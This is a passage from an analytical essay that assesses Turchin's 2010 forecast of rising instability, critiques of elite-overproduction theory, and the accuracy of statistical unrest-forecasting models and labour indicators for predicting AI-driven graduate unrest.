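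### The 2010 forecast and the 2020 retrospective

In early 2010 the journal Nature asked scientists what they expected of the next decade. Turchin (2020), in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, recalls that he already had a model and that its results for the United States were frightening. His very short published letter warned that western Europe and the United States would probably become less stable over those ten years. He published the full model three years later.

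In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) compared the forecast with what happened. They used two measures from the Cross-National Time-Series archive, which counts political events in about 200 countries. The first is anti-government demonstrations, which are peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies. The second is riots, which are violent demonstrations or clashes involving more than 100 people. Turchin and Korotayev left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

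The data cover the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain from 1946 to 2018, and omit Germany because reunification complicates its figures. In the United States, demonstrations and riots both peaked in the late 1960s, fell to a low level, then rose about tenfold after 2010. Britain's earlier peak came in the early 1980s, but its rise after 2010 was similar, as were those in France, Italy and Spain.

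The mix of events also changed. Riots dominated American unrest in the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. In Britain, riots were about twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but demonstrations were far more common in the 2010s. The forecast therefore came true mainly as peaceful protest, the mildest outcome that people call instability.

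Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the prediction was accurate. They finished the analysis in January 2020 and added a postscript after the murder of George Floyd set off protests across the United States that May. In it, they acknowledged that nobody using the theory had predicted Covid-19, but argued that epidemics are more common in periods of crisis and that this one had added to the pressure. This after-the-fact explanation adds little support, because a decade without a pandemic would not have counted against the theory.

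### Would a simpler method have done as well?

The forecast deserves credit for going against the trend. By 2010 violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and anyone extrapolating from that would have predicted a calm decade. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argued that violence had declined, came out in 2011.

However, an increase is easier to predict when the starting level is very low. A country that goes from one riot every two years to five a year has had a tenfold increase but may still be quite peaceful. The letter included no probability and did not define instability or specify how large a rise would count. Turchin and Korotayev chose the measures when the decade was almost over.

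The cycles in past American violence also pointed to trouble around 2020. *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) catalogued 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and other violent events, and found a shorter cycle on top of a very long one. The shorter cycle had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Early readers thought the forecast was based on this cycle. Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability* described Turchin's letter as an argument about a predictable 50-year cycle, and the economist Robin Hanson read Turchin's work the same way in Overcoming Bias' *USA Beware 2020*. Hanson added that the longer cycle pointed to a peak in the decades around 2040.

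Turchin and Korotayev say they left the 50-year cycle out of the model and that forecasters should measure the pressure for instability instead of counting years. But both methods predicted that instability would rise around 2020, so the rise cannot show which one works.

The similar timing of protest across countries is also a problem. In 2010 Turchin had a model only for the United States. *Modelling Social Pressures* (Ortmans et al., 2017) applied the formula to Britain when most of the decade had passed, and by 2020 there was still no full model for France, Italy or Spain. Yet protest rose in all five countries at about the same time. It also rose in the Arab world and elsewhere, and Korotayev had written about a global wave of unrest in the 2010s.

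A common cause, such as the financial crisis, social media or the example of protests in other countries, could explain this pattern even if elites played no part. The index excludes influences from abroad by design. If protest rose in nine out of ten countries, a forecaster who picked five at random and predicted a rise in each would have a 59% chance of getting all five right (0.9<sup>5</sup>). A better test would be whether protest rose more in countries where the index had risen than in countries where it had not.

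Poland's index, calculated from real figures for its elite, declined slightly after 2010. Stachowiak and Pasek treat this as a failure in one passage, because polarisation grew and large women's marches took place, and as a success in another, because there was no violent revolt and power changed hands legally in 2023. Unless instability is defined in advance, the same events can count for or against the theory.

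Turchin and Korotayev were also evaluating their own work, since Turchin had made the forecast and Korotayev had helped to build the British model. They published their data and code, so others can check their calculations. They checked the event counts against Turchin's own database, which ends in 2010 and so cannot confirm the later rise. Their chart of the index uses real data only through 2011 and projections from 2012. The retrospective shows that unrest rose, but not that the pressures behind the forecast rose too. Turchin had expected demand for labour to stagnate until 2020 and wages to keep falling behind, and the retrospective does not report whether either happened.

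Turchin and Korotayev also did not test the elite factor separately. They could have recalculated the index without it and compared the two versions, but the result would have been hard to interpret because they derived elite numbers from wages.

### Objections and replies

The historian Bret Devereaux makes two main criticisms in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021). One is that individuals can change history too much for general laws to hold. Conditions on the Eurasian steppe had favoured a conqueror like Chinggis Khan for about two thousand years before he was born, but nobody else united it so completely, and the consequences extended to Europe's overseas expansion.

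The other criticism is about the evidence. Rome is one of the best-documented ancient societies, but estimates of Roman Italy's population range from about 5 million to three or four times that. Historians have only one figure for the size of the top census class, from 225 BC, and it may be wrong. Devereaux argues that nobody could detect modest growth in the Roman elite from such data without already assuming it.

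In *On Testing Theories in History*, Turchin replies to another of Devereaux's posts. He says the main test of elite overproduction is the United States since 1789, not the ancient world, and that the theory has done well there. He also denies attacking history as a discipline and argues that flawed data can still be useful if researchers account for how the data were collected.

The reply is only partly convincing. Turchin and Korotayev's own list of cases that the theory has explained includes three Roman crises. Nearly every case on the list is a crisis, so the list has the weakness that Geddes identified in studies that choose cases by their outcome. A fairer test would include many periods with too many elites and no breakdown. Even for modern America, where good data exist, Turchin calculated the size of the elite instead of counting it.

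The political scientist Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, argues that Turchin keeps changing what he means by "elite," a complaint Francis Fukuyama had also made. Mounk sees little sign of a surplus if the word means people with degrees. American households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree had a median income of $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households, and recent graduates were no more likely to be underemployed than three decades earlier. If it means people who hold rare positions such as professorships, he argues, there have always been too many candidates, and most who fail find decent work elsewhere.

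Mounk adds that the people behind America's recent political upheaval do not fit the theory, since most of Donald Trump's new supporters are working-class voters rather than frustrated academics. Turchin could answer that the theory requires both a discontented public and a few leaders from the elite. Mounk's argument is weaker for the youngest graduates, whose unemployment rate has risen above that of all workers. But that change began too late to explain the unrest of the early 2010s.

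Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, doubt that disappointed elites are dangerous, noting that groups with high status and low pay have long existed without destabilising politics. They expect instability to come instead from ageing populations that strain public budgets, especially in China. They also point out that the share of Chinese people with higher education is rising steeply, so by Turchin's reasoning China should face greater danger than the United States.

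### What Turchin and others say about AI

Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that AI will be more destabilising than earlier machines because it displaces people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to organise. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as machines replaced them, with no political effect, because horses have no power. Men without degrees have lost ground since the 1970s, but without leaders or organisations they could do little except vote for populists.

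Turchin worries most about lawyers, who have often led revolutions. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of new law graduates earning around $190,000 and about half earning around $60,000. Many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expects "a huge destabilizing shock" over roughly a decade. According to the essay, societies with many such graduates usually end up with a revolution or a civil war.

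Turchin calls the overproduction of highly educated young people the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring, a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. Germany's surplus of lawyers had ended well before 1848, and unemployed graduates were a small minority of Tunisia's protesters. After 2010, when Turchin's index was rising, the main result in rich democracies was peaceful demonstrations. In a reply to a reader, Turchin accepted that the number of Americans in their twenties had peaked in the late 2010s and was falling. This lowers one part of the index, though he did not consider that part the most important.

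Lichtenberg reports that in 2025 Turchin told Fortune elite overproduction was visible in the surplus of university degrees and the high unemployment of recent graduates. According to the list of articles in Turchin's *Public Writing*, he wrote in the French magazine Le Point that December that New York's new socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, represented the anger of educated people who could not enter the elite. If he is right, they expressed that anger through an election. His 2026 work includes an interim assessment of what he calls "our revolution" in the United States and a structural-demographic analysis of Chile.

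Two other articles connect the theory to AI more directly, but neither offers a new calculation. Small Wars Journal (2025) warned that a collapse in elite employment could be catastrophic for the whole United States. New Geography's *AI is Killing Jobs and Fueling Campus Radicalism* blamed an angry class of degree holders for riots in Los Angeles and pro-Palestinian campus protests. Its title overstates the evidence, because the campus protests were about a war and began in 2023, before AI had much effect on graduate hiring.

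The American, British and Polish versions of the index have no term for AI or for graduates' job prospects, so AI could affect them only indirectly. If AI halved the pay of junior lawyers while GDP and production workers' pay stayed the same, Turchin's index would not change. If AI raised GDP per head by 10% while production workers' pay stayed the same, popular hardship would rise by 10% and the calculated size of the elite would start to grow faster, even if every law graduate found a good job.

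## How accurately unrest can be forecast

Turchin's 2010 forecast was too vague to score properly. Other researchers build statistical models that estimate the risk of unrest in many countries every year, so anyone can check how often the warnings are right. Nobody designed these models with AI or graduates in mind, but a warning system for graduate unrest would face the same difficulties.

### How the IMF's model works

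*Forecasting Social Unrest* (Redl and Hlatshwayo, 2021) estimates, for 125 countries, the probability of an unrest event in the following year. An unrest event is a spike in protests or riots, which the International Monetary Fund identifies from newspaper reports. The resulting risk index covers 1996 to 2020 and draws on more than 340 economic, social and political indicators, including youth unemployment.

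They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One tree might first separate countries that had unrest last year from those that did not, then divide the first group by whether food prices rose by more than 8%, and so on until each small group is mostly calm or mostly troubled. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. To reduce this problem, a random forest builds each tree from a random sample of past country-years, using only a random few indicators at each division, and averages the results. It can also detect combinations of indicators that nobody specified beforehand, for example if youth unemployment mattered only where food was expensive.

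Redl and Hlatshwayo trained the model on past years and tested it on the next one. To forecast 2012, for example, the model learns how conditions in each year up to 2010 related to unrest a year later, then applies what it learned to conditions in 2011. Like a real forecaster, the model uses no data from the year it is forecasting or later.

### What the IMF's model catches and misses

On average, the model had a recall of 70.9% and a precision of 30.8%, and the base rate of unrest events was 16.1%. At these rates, 1,000 country-years would include 161 events, of which the model would catch about 114 and miss 47. It would raise about 370 alarms, and about 256 of them would be false.

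These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages of yearly results. Suppose a model raises 10 alarms in one year, 5 of them correct, and 40 in the next, 8 of them correct. Its yearly precision is 50% and then 20%, an average of 35%, but only 13 of its 50 alarms (26%) are correct.

For the 125 countries in a typical year, the model would raise alarms in about 46 and be right about 14 of them. It would miss six of the 20 countries that had an unrest event. The alarms are useful because a country with one has a 31% chance of unrest, compared with about 7% for a country without one. But most alarms are false, and whether that matters depends on how people respond to them. Asking diplomats to read up on 46 countries takes little effort, whereas a government that arrested student leaders after every alarm would usually be responding to a false one, and might provoke the protest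 it feared.

According to the IMF summary, the model is right about two-thirds of the time. A forecast of calm everywhere would be right 84% of the time but would never give a warning. Accuracy is a poor measure of a forecast when most years are calm, so recall and precision are more informative.

The model did worst around the Arab Spring. One likely reason is that its strongest predictors are measures of past unrest, and Tunisia and its neighbours had been fairly quiet. The data are also annual, and Egypt's uprising started less than six weeks after Tunisia's, too soon for Tunisia's to affect a forecast based on the previous year.

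### Which indicators the forest relied on

To find out what drove the predictions, Redl and Hlatshwayo calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the indicators behind it. In an invented example, the average country has a 16% risk of unrest. Adding high food inflation raises the estimate to 22%, adding recent unrest instead raises it to 26%, and adding both raises it to 40%. Food inflation adds 6 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 10. Recent unrest adds 10 or 18 points, an average of 14. The two values add up to the full 24-point rise.

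The main drivers in Redl and Hlatshwayo's model included high levels of earlier unrest, food price inflation, unrest in neighbouring countries and mobile phone ownership. They do not highlight youth unemployment, though it was available to the model. This is some evidence against joblessness being a strong warning sign on its own, but it is not decisive. If unemployment caused protests last year and is still causing them, adding the unemployment rate to a model that already includes last year's protests improves its forecasts little. Related indicators can also make each other look less important, especially when there are more than 340 indicators in total. Youth unemployment is also a poor measure of graduate underemployment.

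Unrest is also a milder outcome than the one that worries most commentators on AI. In a rich democracy, a spike in protest rarely threatens the government. A good forecast of unrest would therefore cover the third link in the chain, from disappointment to mobilisation, but not the fourth.

### Goldstone's model of rarer and worse events

The best-known model of more serious instability comes from a task force funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes" as instability. Adverse regime changes include coups against elected governments and the collapse of states. The model excludes peaceful transitions to democracy and ordinary election defeats, so it would count Spain and Greece after 2008 as stable. Its lead author, Jack Goldstone, also proposed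 the Political Stress Indicator, but the model uses none of that index's components.

Episodes of instability are rare. There were 141 in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9%. Goldstone and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. They matched each country where instability began with three countries from the same region that were stable at the time, and compared conditions in all four countries two years before the instability began.

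They tried a long list of variables and kept four:

- **Type of regime**, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy.
- **Infant mortality** relative to the world average, which largely reflects how poor and badly governed a country is.
- **Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries.**
- **Official discrimination** against at least one minority.

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies with factionalism, in which elections matter but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Other things being equal, their odds of instability were about 37 times those of full autocracies (95% confidence interval 13.5 to 101). The odds for full democracies did not differ significantly from those for full autocracies.

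The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data behind the factionalism category partly record low-level political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of regime type hardly changed, which suggests that factional politics is a warning sign in its own right.

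Many popular explanations made no significant difference once the four variables were in the model. These include youth bulges, economic growth, inflation, income inequality, and the shares of people who had completed secondary and post-secondary education. The published list of rejected variables is partial and includes no measure of unemployment. A variable can also be a real cause without improving a forecast. For example, the share of adults with degrees changes so slowly that it could hardly explain why a country broke down in one year rather than another.

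### Eighteen warnings and 233 false alarms

To test the model, Goldstone and colleagues simulated forecasts for 1995 to 2004, ranking every country by risk each year using conditions from two years before. They flagged the riskiest fifth of countries each year. Instability began in 21 cases, and 18 of them had been flagged, a recall of 86%. Of the 1,225 stable country-years, 992, or 81%, were not flagged.

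The remaining 233 stable country-years were false alarms, so precision was only 18 out of 251, or 7%. That is still about four times the base rate of 1.7% in those years. The table shows both sets of results per 1,000 country-years, rounded.

| Per 1,000 country-years | Redl and Hlatshwayo: spikes in protest or riot | Goldstone and colleagues: war, genocide or regime breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 161 | 17 |
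| Events caught | 114 | 14 |
| Events missed | 47 | 2 |
| False alarms | 256 | 187 |
| Recall | 71% | 86% |
| Precision | 31% | 7% |

Goldstone's model separates dangerous country-years from safe ones better than the IMF's does, but a much smaller share of its alarms are correct because the events it forecasts are about a tenth as common. The frustration indicator in Huntington's book would have had the same base-rate problem if used to forecast a rare event.

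The model is better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting the year they will break down. Of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth, almost half have an onset of instability within five years and nearly 70% within ten. This is much more useful to a development agency planning a decade of aid than to a government trying to anticipate unrest in the next few months.

The model is harder to use for rich democracies. Goldstone and colleagues classed every member of the OECD as a full democracy, and most have low infant mortality and peaceful neighbours. The United States does not appear in their list of episodes. Britain appears once, for the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1971, and France once, for the 1958 crisis that ended the Fourth Republic. These are too few cases for any statistical method to identify the warning signs of breakdown in such countries. A surplus of graduates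 would raise the model's estimate only if it changed one of the four variables, most plausibly by making politics more factional.

### Accuracy that peaked in the test period

The 1995–2004 test was only partly independent of the data used to build the model. Each variable's weight was estimated only from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues chose the four variables and five regime categories using data that ran to 2003, so they had already seen most of the events in the test. Four of the 21 events were new to the data, and the model ranked three of them in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but four events are too few to establish the model's accuracy.

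Later years provided a fairer test of the model. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that its predictive power varied substantially over time, peaked in 1995–2004, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies even though the model rates full autocracies as its safest category, do not fully explain the decline.

One reason may be that the original researchers unintentionally fitted the model too closely to the years they studied. Bowlsby and colleagues emphasise another reason, that the causes of instability change over time. They found similar problems in models of non-violent uprisings and armed conflict, so the weakness is not limited to Goldstone's model. They also warn that successful predictions do not prove the theory behind a model.

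The causes of instability can change, which is a serious problem for any forecast about AI. If the relationship between institutions and instability shifted within about ten years, a relationship estimated from Tunisian or Bangladeshi graduates may not hold for American graduates in the 2030s. Past data also cannot contain the effects of machines that do graduate work, so a model trained on that data must assume that AI-driven underemployment resembles the older kinds.

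Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) tested the models in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* on years they had not used to build them. They criticised earlier researchers who had built and tested models on the same data, or had not tested their predictions at all. They also used only indicators that are still updated. Goldstone's model can no longer produce forecasts in its original form because its measure of official discrimination has not been updated since 2009.

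Their data contain 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years from 1976 to 2017, a base rate of 2.0%. They added predictors one at a time from a large set of candidates and stopped when adding another no longer improved the forecasts. They ended up with only three: type of government, infant mortality, and years since the last instability.

Baillie and colleagues scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as a forecaster lowers the alarm threshold to catch more events. A random ranking scores about the same as the base rate. The one-year model scored 0.108 and the two-year model 0.115. With a 2% base rate, the one-year score is about five times chance, but on average roughly eight of every nine alarms would still be false.

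### Mass non-violent uprisings

If graduates in a rich country formed a mass movement, it would probably be non-violent, so models of civil war are a poor guide to it. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2015) compared four theories of why such movements begin. Grievance theories emphasise hardship and injustice, and modernisation theory emphasises development and the social changes it brings. Resource mobilisation theory focuses on people's capacity to organise, and political opportunity theory focuses on openings in the political system, such as a divided or weakened government.

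Chenoweth and Ulfelder chose a few variables for each theory and tested how well each set predicted uprisings in data not used to fit the models. They used AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks cases, and the logarithmic score, which also penalizes misplaced confidence. If an uprising happens after one model gave it a 30% chance and another gave it 3%, the first model gets the better logarithmic score (log(0.30) = −1.2 versus log(0.03) = −3.5), even if both ranked the country equally high.

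The political opportunity variables did best, though grievance and resource mobilisation also had some explanatory power. This ranking fits the countries compared earlier, where the behaviour of soldiers and the chance to vote leaders out mattered more than the number of unemployed graduates. It also suggests that a forecaster with an exact count of underemployed graduates would still lack the most useful information.

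Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the best variables from all four theories to forecast uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that the decisions of the people involved may matter more than background conditions. That is a reasonable reading, but the two years included the Arab Spring, which other models also failed to forecast, and their model might have done better in a calmer period.

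### Why revolutions take people by surprise

The economist Timur Kuran gave a reason to expect forecasts of unrest to fail. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak, because dissent is risky when few others join in. He called this preference falsification. A government can therefore look secure when most people privately want it gone, and a small event that makes the opposition seem slightly stronger can bring it down.

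Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Fifty will march against the government whatever happens. Another 100 will join once 100 people are marching, 350 more once 150 are marching, and 400 more once 500 are marching. The last 100 will never march. On an ordinary day 50 people march, which is too few for anyone else to join, so the town looks loyal.

Then the police beat a student, and 50 of the people who had been waiting for a crowd of 100 become willing to march with only 50 others. They join, which brings the crowd to 100. The other 50 who were waiting for 100 now join too, making 150. The group of 350 follows, making 500, and finally the group of 400. The crowd grows from 50 to 900, although the beating changed the minds of only 5% of the town.

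To predict the crowd, an analyst who visited before the beating would have needed to know each person's private threshold for joining it. People in a dictatorship have good reasons to hide that threshold, and they may not know it themselves. Better economic data would not solve the problem, because two towns with the same unemployment, prices and number of open dissidents can end up with completely different crowds.

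The argument fits the revolutions that ended communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised governments, protesters and foreign experts alike. It also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards, when people who had kept quiet become eager to say how much they had always hated the regime. For the same reason, surveys in which Tunisians and Egyptians recalled joining the 2011 uprisings may overstate how many took part.

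However, Kuran's theory is difficult to test, because it attributes an uprising to discontent that nobody could observe beforehand. It can also account for a country that stays calm, since people's thresholds may not have been distributed in a way that let protest spread. Some forecasting is still possible under the theory. If most of the town were content, no beating would bring out 900 people, so measures of hardship or of political openings can help to identify places where a cascade is possible. Predicting the month, or the event that triggers it, is much harder.

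Kuran's problem, that people hide their discontent until enough others show theirs, is smaller in democracies. People can tell a pollster that they despise the prime minister without fear of arrest, and elections reveal a good deal of discontent every few years. A rise in graduates' votes for radical parties would be visible well before any threat to the political system. But protests can still grow suddenly where everyone speaks freely, because some people wait for a crowd for reasons other than fear. A graduate may stay at home because she thinks a march of 50 people is pointless, and then go to one of 50,000.

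### Current warning systems

Researchers now publish forecasts of political violence every month. ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for small squares of territory. ACLED, an organisation that records protests and political violence worldwide, runs a Conflict Alert System that forecasts violent events up to six months ahead. Monthly data reflect changes much sooner than the yearly figures in the older models, and regular publication lets anyone compare the forecasts with what followed.

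Both systems mainly forecast battles, attacks on civilians and other organised violence. They could be valuable to aid agencies in Sudan or Myanmar, but neither is designed to predict protests such as Spanish graduates occupying a square. Forecasts of this kind tend to be most accurate where fighting is already under way, since last month's violence is a good guide to next month's. AI-driven unrest in a rich democracy would be a first outbreak in a peaceful country, which is much harder to predict.

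Newer machine-learning work reports much higher scores. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) combines ACLED's records with World Bank statistics, expert ratings of democracy and a large database of news reports. The system is meant to give 6 to 12 months' warning. The data cover 5,830 country-years between 2000 and 2023, of which 662, or 11.4%, had an instability event. The best of the five methods tested, a random forest, reached an AUC of 0.95. The main predictors include population, GDP per head, quality of government and unstable inflation.

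Whether the model would rank next year's risks as well depends on how the researchers split the training and test data. If they divide country-years at random, the model may train on Syria in 2013 and 2015 and then "forecast" Syria in 2014. Population makes this easier because it changes so little from year to year that the model can use it to identify the country. A forest can learn that a country with about 20 million people and a certain income is usually at war, and score well without learning how wars begin. Training only on earlier years, as Redl and Hlatshwayo did, prevents this.

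A model also looks better when the data include places with almost no chance of unrest. The 2026 data cover 265 countries and territories, many more than the roughly 195 sovereign states. In the example that introduced AUC, the model ordered five of six pairs of countries correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Adding three quiet islands that score lower than any of the original five countries raises this to 11 of 12 pairs and an AUC of 0.92, though the model is no better at telling the original five apart. Average precision, the measure that Baillie and colleagues prefer, stays at 0.83.

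Even a model with a genuine AUC of 0.95 would raise many false alarms. It could catch 88% of events and wrongly flag 12% of calm country-years. With a base rate of 11.4%, slightly less than half of its alarms would then be correct.

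## Which indicators could give early warning

The IMF's model uses more than 340 indicators, and most of its alarms are still false. A forecaster focused on graduates will watch only a handful of figures, most of which statisticians collect for other purposes, and needs a way to tell which ones are useful.

### Five tests for an indicator

A good early-warning indicator would pass five tests:

1. It moves before unrest begins, early enough for someone to act.
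2. It separates unrest years from calm ones, so that a worrying reading is clearly more common before unrest than at other times.
3. It comes out quickly.
4. It is comparable across countries.
5. Governments cannot easily alter it.

An indicator that changes before unrest is useful only if forecasters get the figures in time. If graduate unemployment starts to rise a year before a protest but forecasters get the figure 14 months after the rise, they have no warning. Testing whether an indicator distinguishes countries that had uprisings from calm ones requires figures from both. Because any one country has few uprisings, researchers have to pool many countries to learn how an indicator behaves before unrest, and they can do that only if "graduate" and "unemployed" mean roughly the same thing in all of them.

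### How much one signal changes the risk

Suppose that high graduate unemployment occurs in 50% of unrest years and 35% of calm ones, and that the base rate of unrest is 16%, as in the IMF's data. Of 1,000 country-years, 160 would have unrest, and 80 of those would also have high graduate unemployment. So would 294 of the 840 calm country-years. Unrest would therefore occur in 80 of the 374 country-years with high graduate unemployment, or about 21%. That is only about five percentage points above the base rate, because high graduate unemployment is also common in calm years.

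The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 16% risk is odds of 16 ÷ 84 = 0.19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio, 50 ÷ 35 = 1.43, gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21%. A signal with a ratio of 1 is useless. Raising a 16% risk to 50% would take a ratio of 5.25, and an alarm from the IMF's complete model has a ratio of only about 2.3.

Adding more signals improves the forecast only modestly. A second signal as strong as graduate unemployment would raise the risk from 21% to 28%, but only if it carried completely separate information. Labour indicators overlap a great deal, since the same hiring freeze raises unemployment and lowers pay. For an event with a base rate of 2%, such as civil war, one signal of this strength would raise the risk to 2.8%.

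### Labour indicators

The gap between graduate unemployment and unemployment among all workers filters out ordinary recessions, but it has a poor record as an alarm. Lichtenberg notes that recent American graduates were more likely to be unemployed than the average worker in just eight months from 1990 to 2018, but have been in every month since January 2021. A forecaster who treated a positive gap as a warning would have been on alert for 66 months in a row by June 2026, yet none of the largest American protests in that time was mainly about graduate jobs. The same forecaster would have had no warning in autumn 2011, when Occupy Wall Street, a movement that attracted many indebted graduates, camped in New York's financial district.

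Graduate unemployment gives more warning in some cases than in others. It climbed for four years before Tunisia's revolution but was almost flat in the year of Bangladesh's. The American figures are also published after a delay. In late October 2026, the newest month in the New York Fed's monthly series was June, and the breakdown by degree subject used data from 2024.

Underemployment is a weaker signal still. The American rate has stayed within a few percentage points since 2020, so it barely distinguishes one year from another. The breakdown by subject also suggests that it is a poor measure of AI's effects. According to Lichtenberg, underemployment is highest among graduates in criminal justice (65.8%) and performing arts (63.9%), and the usual jobs in those fields seldom required a degree even long before AI. In the subjects most exposed to AI, the trouble appears in unemployment instead,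 which is 7.8% in computer engineering and 7% in computer science, compared with 0.7% in special education. A forecaster looking for AI's effects should therefore watch unemployment by subject.

Entry-level vacancies in AI-exposed occupations probably fall first, because firms can stop advertising long before anyone loses a job. Many people are watching for layoffs, but as Ratigan (2026) points out in *The Young Jobs Abyss Is the Biggest Risk We Face*, someone a firm never hired does not appear on any layoff list. Goldman Sachs economists, whom Cameron (2026) quotes in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, expect a "low-hire, low-fire" American labour market to last through 2027. Layoff figures could stay low throughout that period while new graduates fail to get a first interview.

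Job websites can count advertisements every day, and a government would struggle to alter records that private companies hold. But an advertisement may be for one post or fifty, and some firms advertise posts they do not intend to fill. More seriously, detailed records cover few countries and few years, so nobody knows whether junior vacancies usually fall before unrest.

The income residual, which compares graduates' actual pay with their expected pay, comes closest to measuring their disappointment. It also has the best evidence of any labour indicator linking it to protest. But it comes much too late to give early warning, because the surveys behind it reach most countries only every few years, and in the American payroll data pay has hardly moved even where hiring has fallen.

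The residual would also miss a fall in pay that affected all graduates, but researchers could partly fix this by continuing to use a formula fitted to earlier data. For example, a formula fitted to 2019 data might predict a salary of $50,000 for a 24-year-old law graduate. If all such graduates earned $40,000 after inflation in 2028, the 2019 formula would show a shortfall of 20%, but a formula refitted that year would predict $40,000 and show none.

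The number of applicants per public-sector post is easy to collect, since examination authorities know it as soon as registration closes. China's 2025 round had at least 75 applicants per post. But a high ratio by itself predicts little, because competition for government jobs was fierce in both China and Bangladesh, and only Bangladesh had a revolt. Governments can also change the ratio easily. Doubling the number of posts would halve it and give real relief, but lowering the maximum age for applicants could also halve it without helping anyone. The ratio is most useful for showing where an unfair rule about public jobs would anger many people.

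### China's changed youth unemployment series

China is the clearest case of a government altering a labour indicator. Its urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023, the third record in three months. In August the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate for what a spokesperson called "further optimization" (Gordon, 2023). The bureau said it wanted to study how to treat students who look for work before they graduate, and when the series returned, it excluded students.

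The bureau argues that the new rate better reflects the situation of young people who have formally entered the workforce. This argument has some merit, since a student who wants weekend shifts in a café is in a different position from a graduate with rent to pay. But international practice is to count anyone who is looking for work and available to start, including students. The change therefore made China's rate harder to compare with other countries' rates and with its own earlier figures.

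Excluding students lowers the unemployment rate and also removes some of the earliest warning, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 young people who are working or looking for work, 800 have left education and 120 of those are unemployed. The other 200 are students, of whom 80 are unemployed. The old rate, which includes students, is 20%, and the new rate, which excludes them, is 15%. If firms then cut their graduate recruitment, and 20 more of the 200 students are still searching in their final year when they had expected to have jobs by spring, the old rate rises to 22%. The new rate stays at 15% until those students graduate.

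Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, reports that the youth unemployment rate under the new method reached 18.9% in August 2026, equalling its highest level. The 21.3% recorded in 2023 measured something different, so the lower figure doesn't show that young people's prospects have improved. The rate also usually falls until June and then jumps as graduates start searching, which makes comparisons between different months misleading. It was 14.9% in June 2026, and by October it had eased from the August peak to 17.2%, according to 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The safest comparison is with the same month in earlier years under the same method. ChinaTechNews' *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) makes this comparison for June and finds the highest June figure since the method changed.

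Other figures offer a partial check on the official rate. ChinaTechNews also reports that spending from the unemployment insurance fund reached 88.1 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, about as much as in the pandemic year of 2020. In a poll of mostly private companies by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, hiring plans fell to a nine-month low in June. A government would have to change several unrelated sources to hide a deterioration that appeared in all of them. It can also make its performance harder to judge by removing a target. Beijing recently dropped its numerical target for creating urban jobs over the next five years, for the first time in decades.

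No national movement over graduate jobs followed China's suspension of a statistical series, so treating the suspension as a warning sign would have raised a false alarm. The suspension does suggest that officials found the number dangerous.

### Political and price indicators

Past unrest was one of the strongest predictors in the IMF's model. Newspapers report protests within a day, and researchers can count them in much the same way almost everywhere, although press censorship lowers the count. The indicator's main weakness is that it cannot anticipate a first outbreak, which is what AI-driven unrest in a rich democracy would be. A low count also doesn't necessarily mean that people are happy with their governments. Protests became rarer in much of the world in early 2020 because people were staying at home.

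Unrest in neighbouring countries can help forecast when protests will start, though it may give only a few weeks' notice. Which countries count as neighbours is less clear now that students in Paris can watch videos from Kathmandu. Complaints also often differ between countries. GlobalCapital's *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* describes deadly riots in Indonesia after politicians awarded themselves new perks, and protests in Madagascar over power and water shortages. People may copy protests in a neighbouring country without sharing its problem, so a forecaster cannot assume that graduates there will protest about jobs.

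Food prices were another main driver in the IMF's model. The United Nations publishes world food prices every month, and no single government can alter them, although many hold down prices at home with subsidies. Food takes a much smaller share of household budgets in rich countries, so a price rise there is less likely to set off protests. Food prices also have nothing to do with AI or degrees, so a forecaster would use them to judge when people who are already angry might act.

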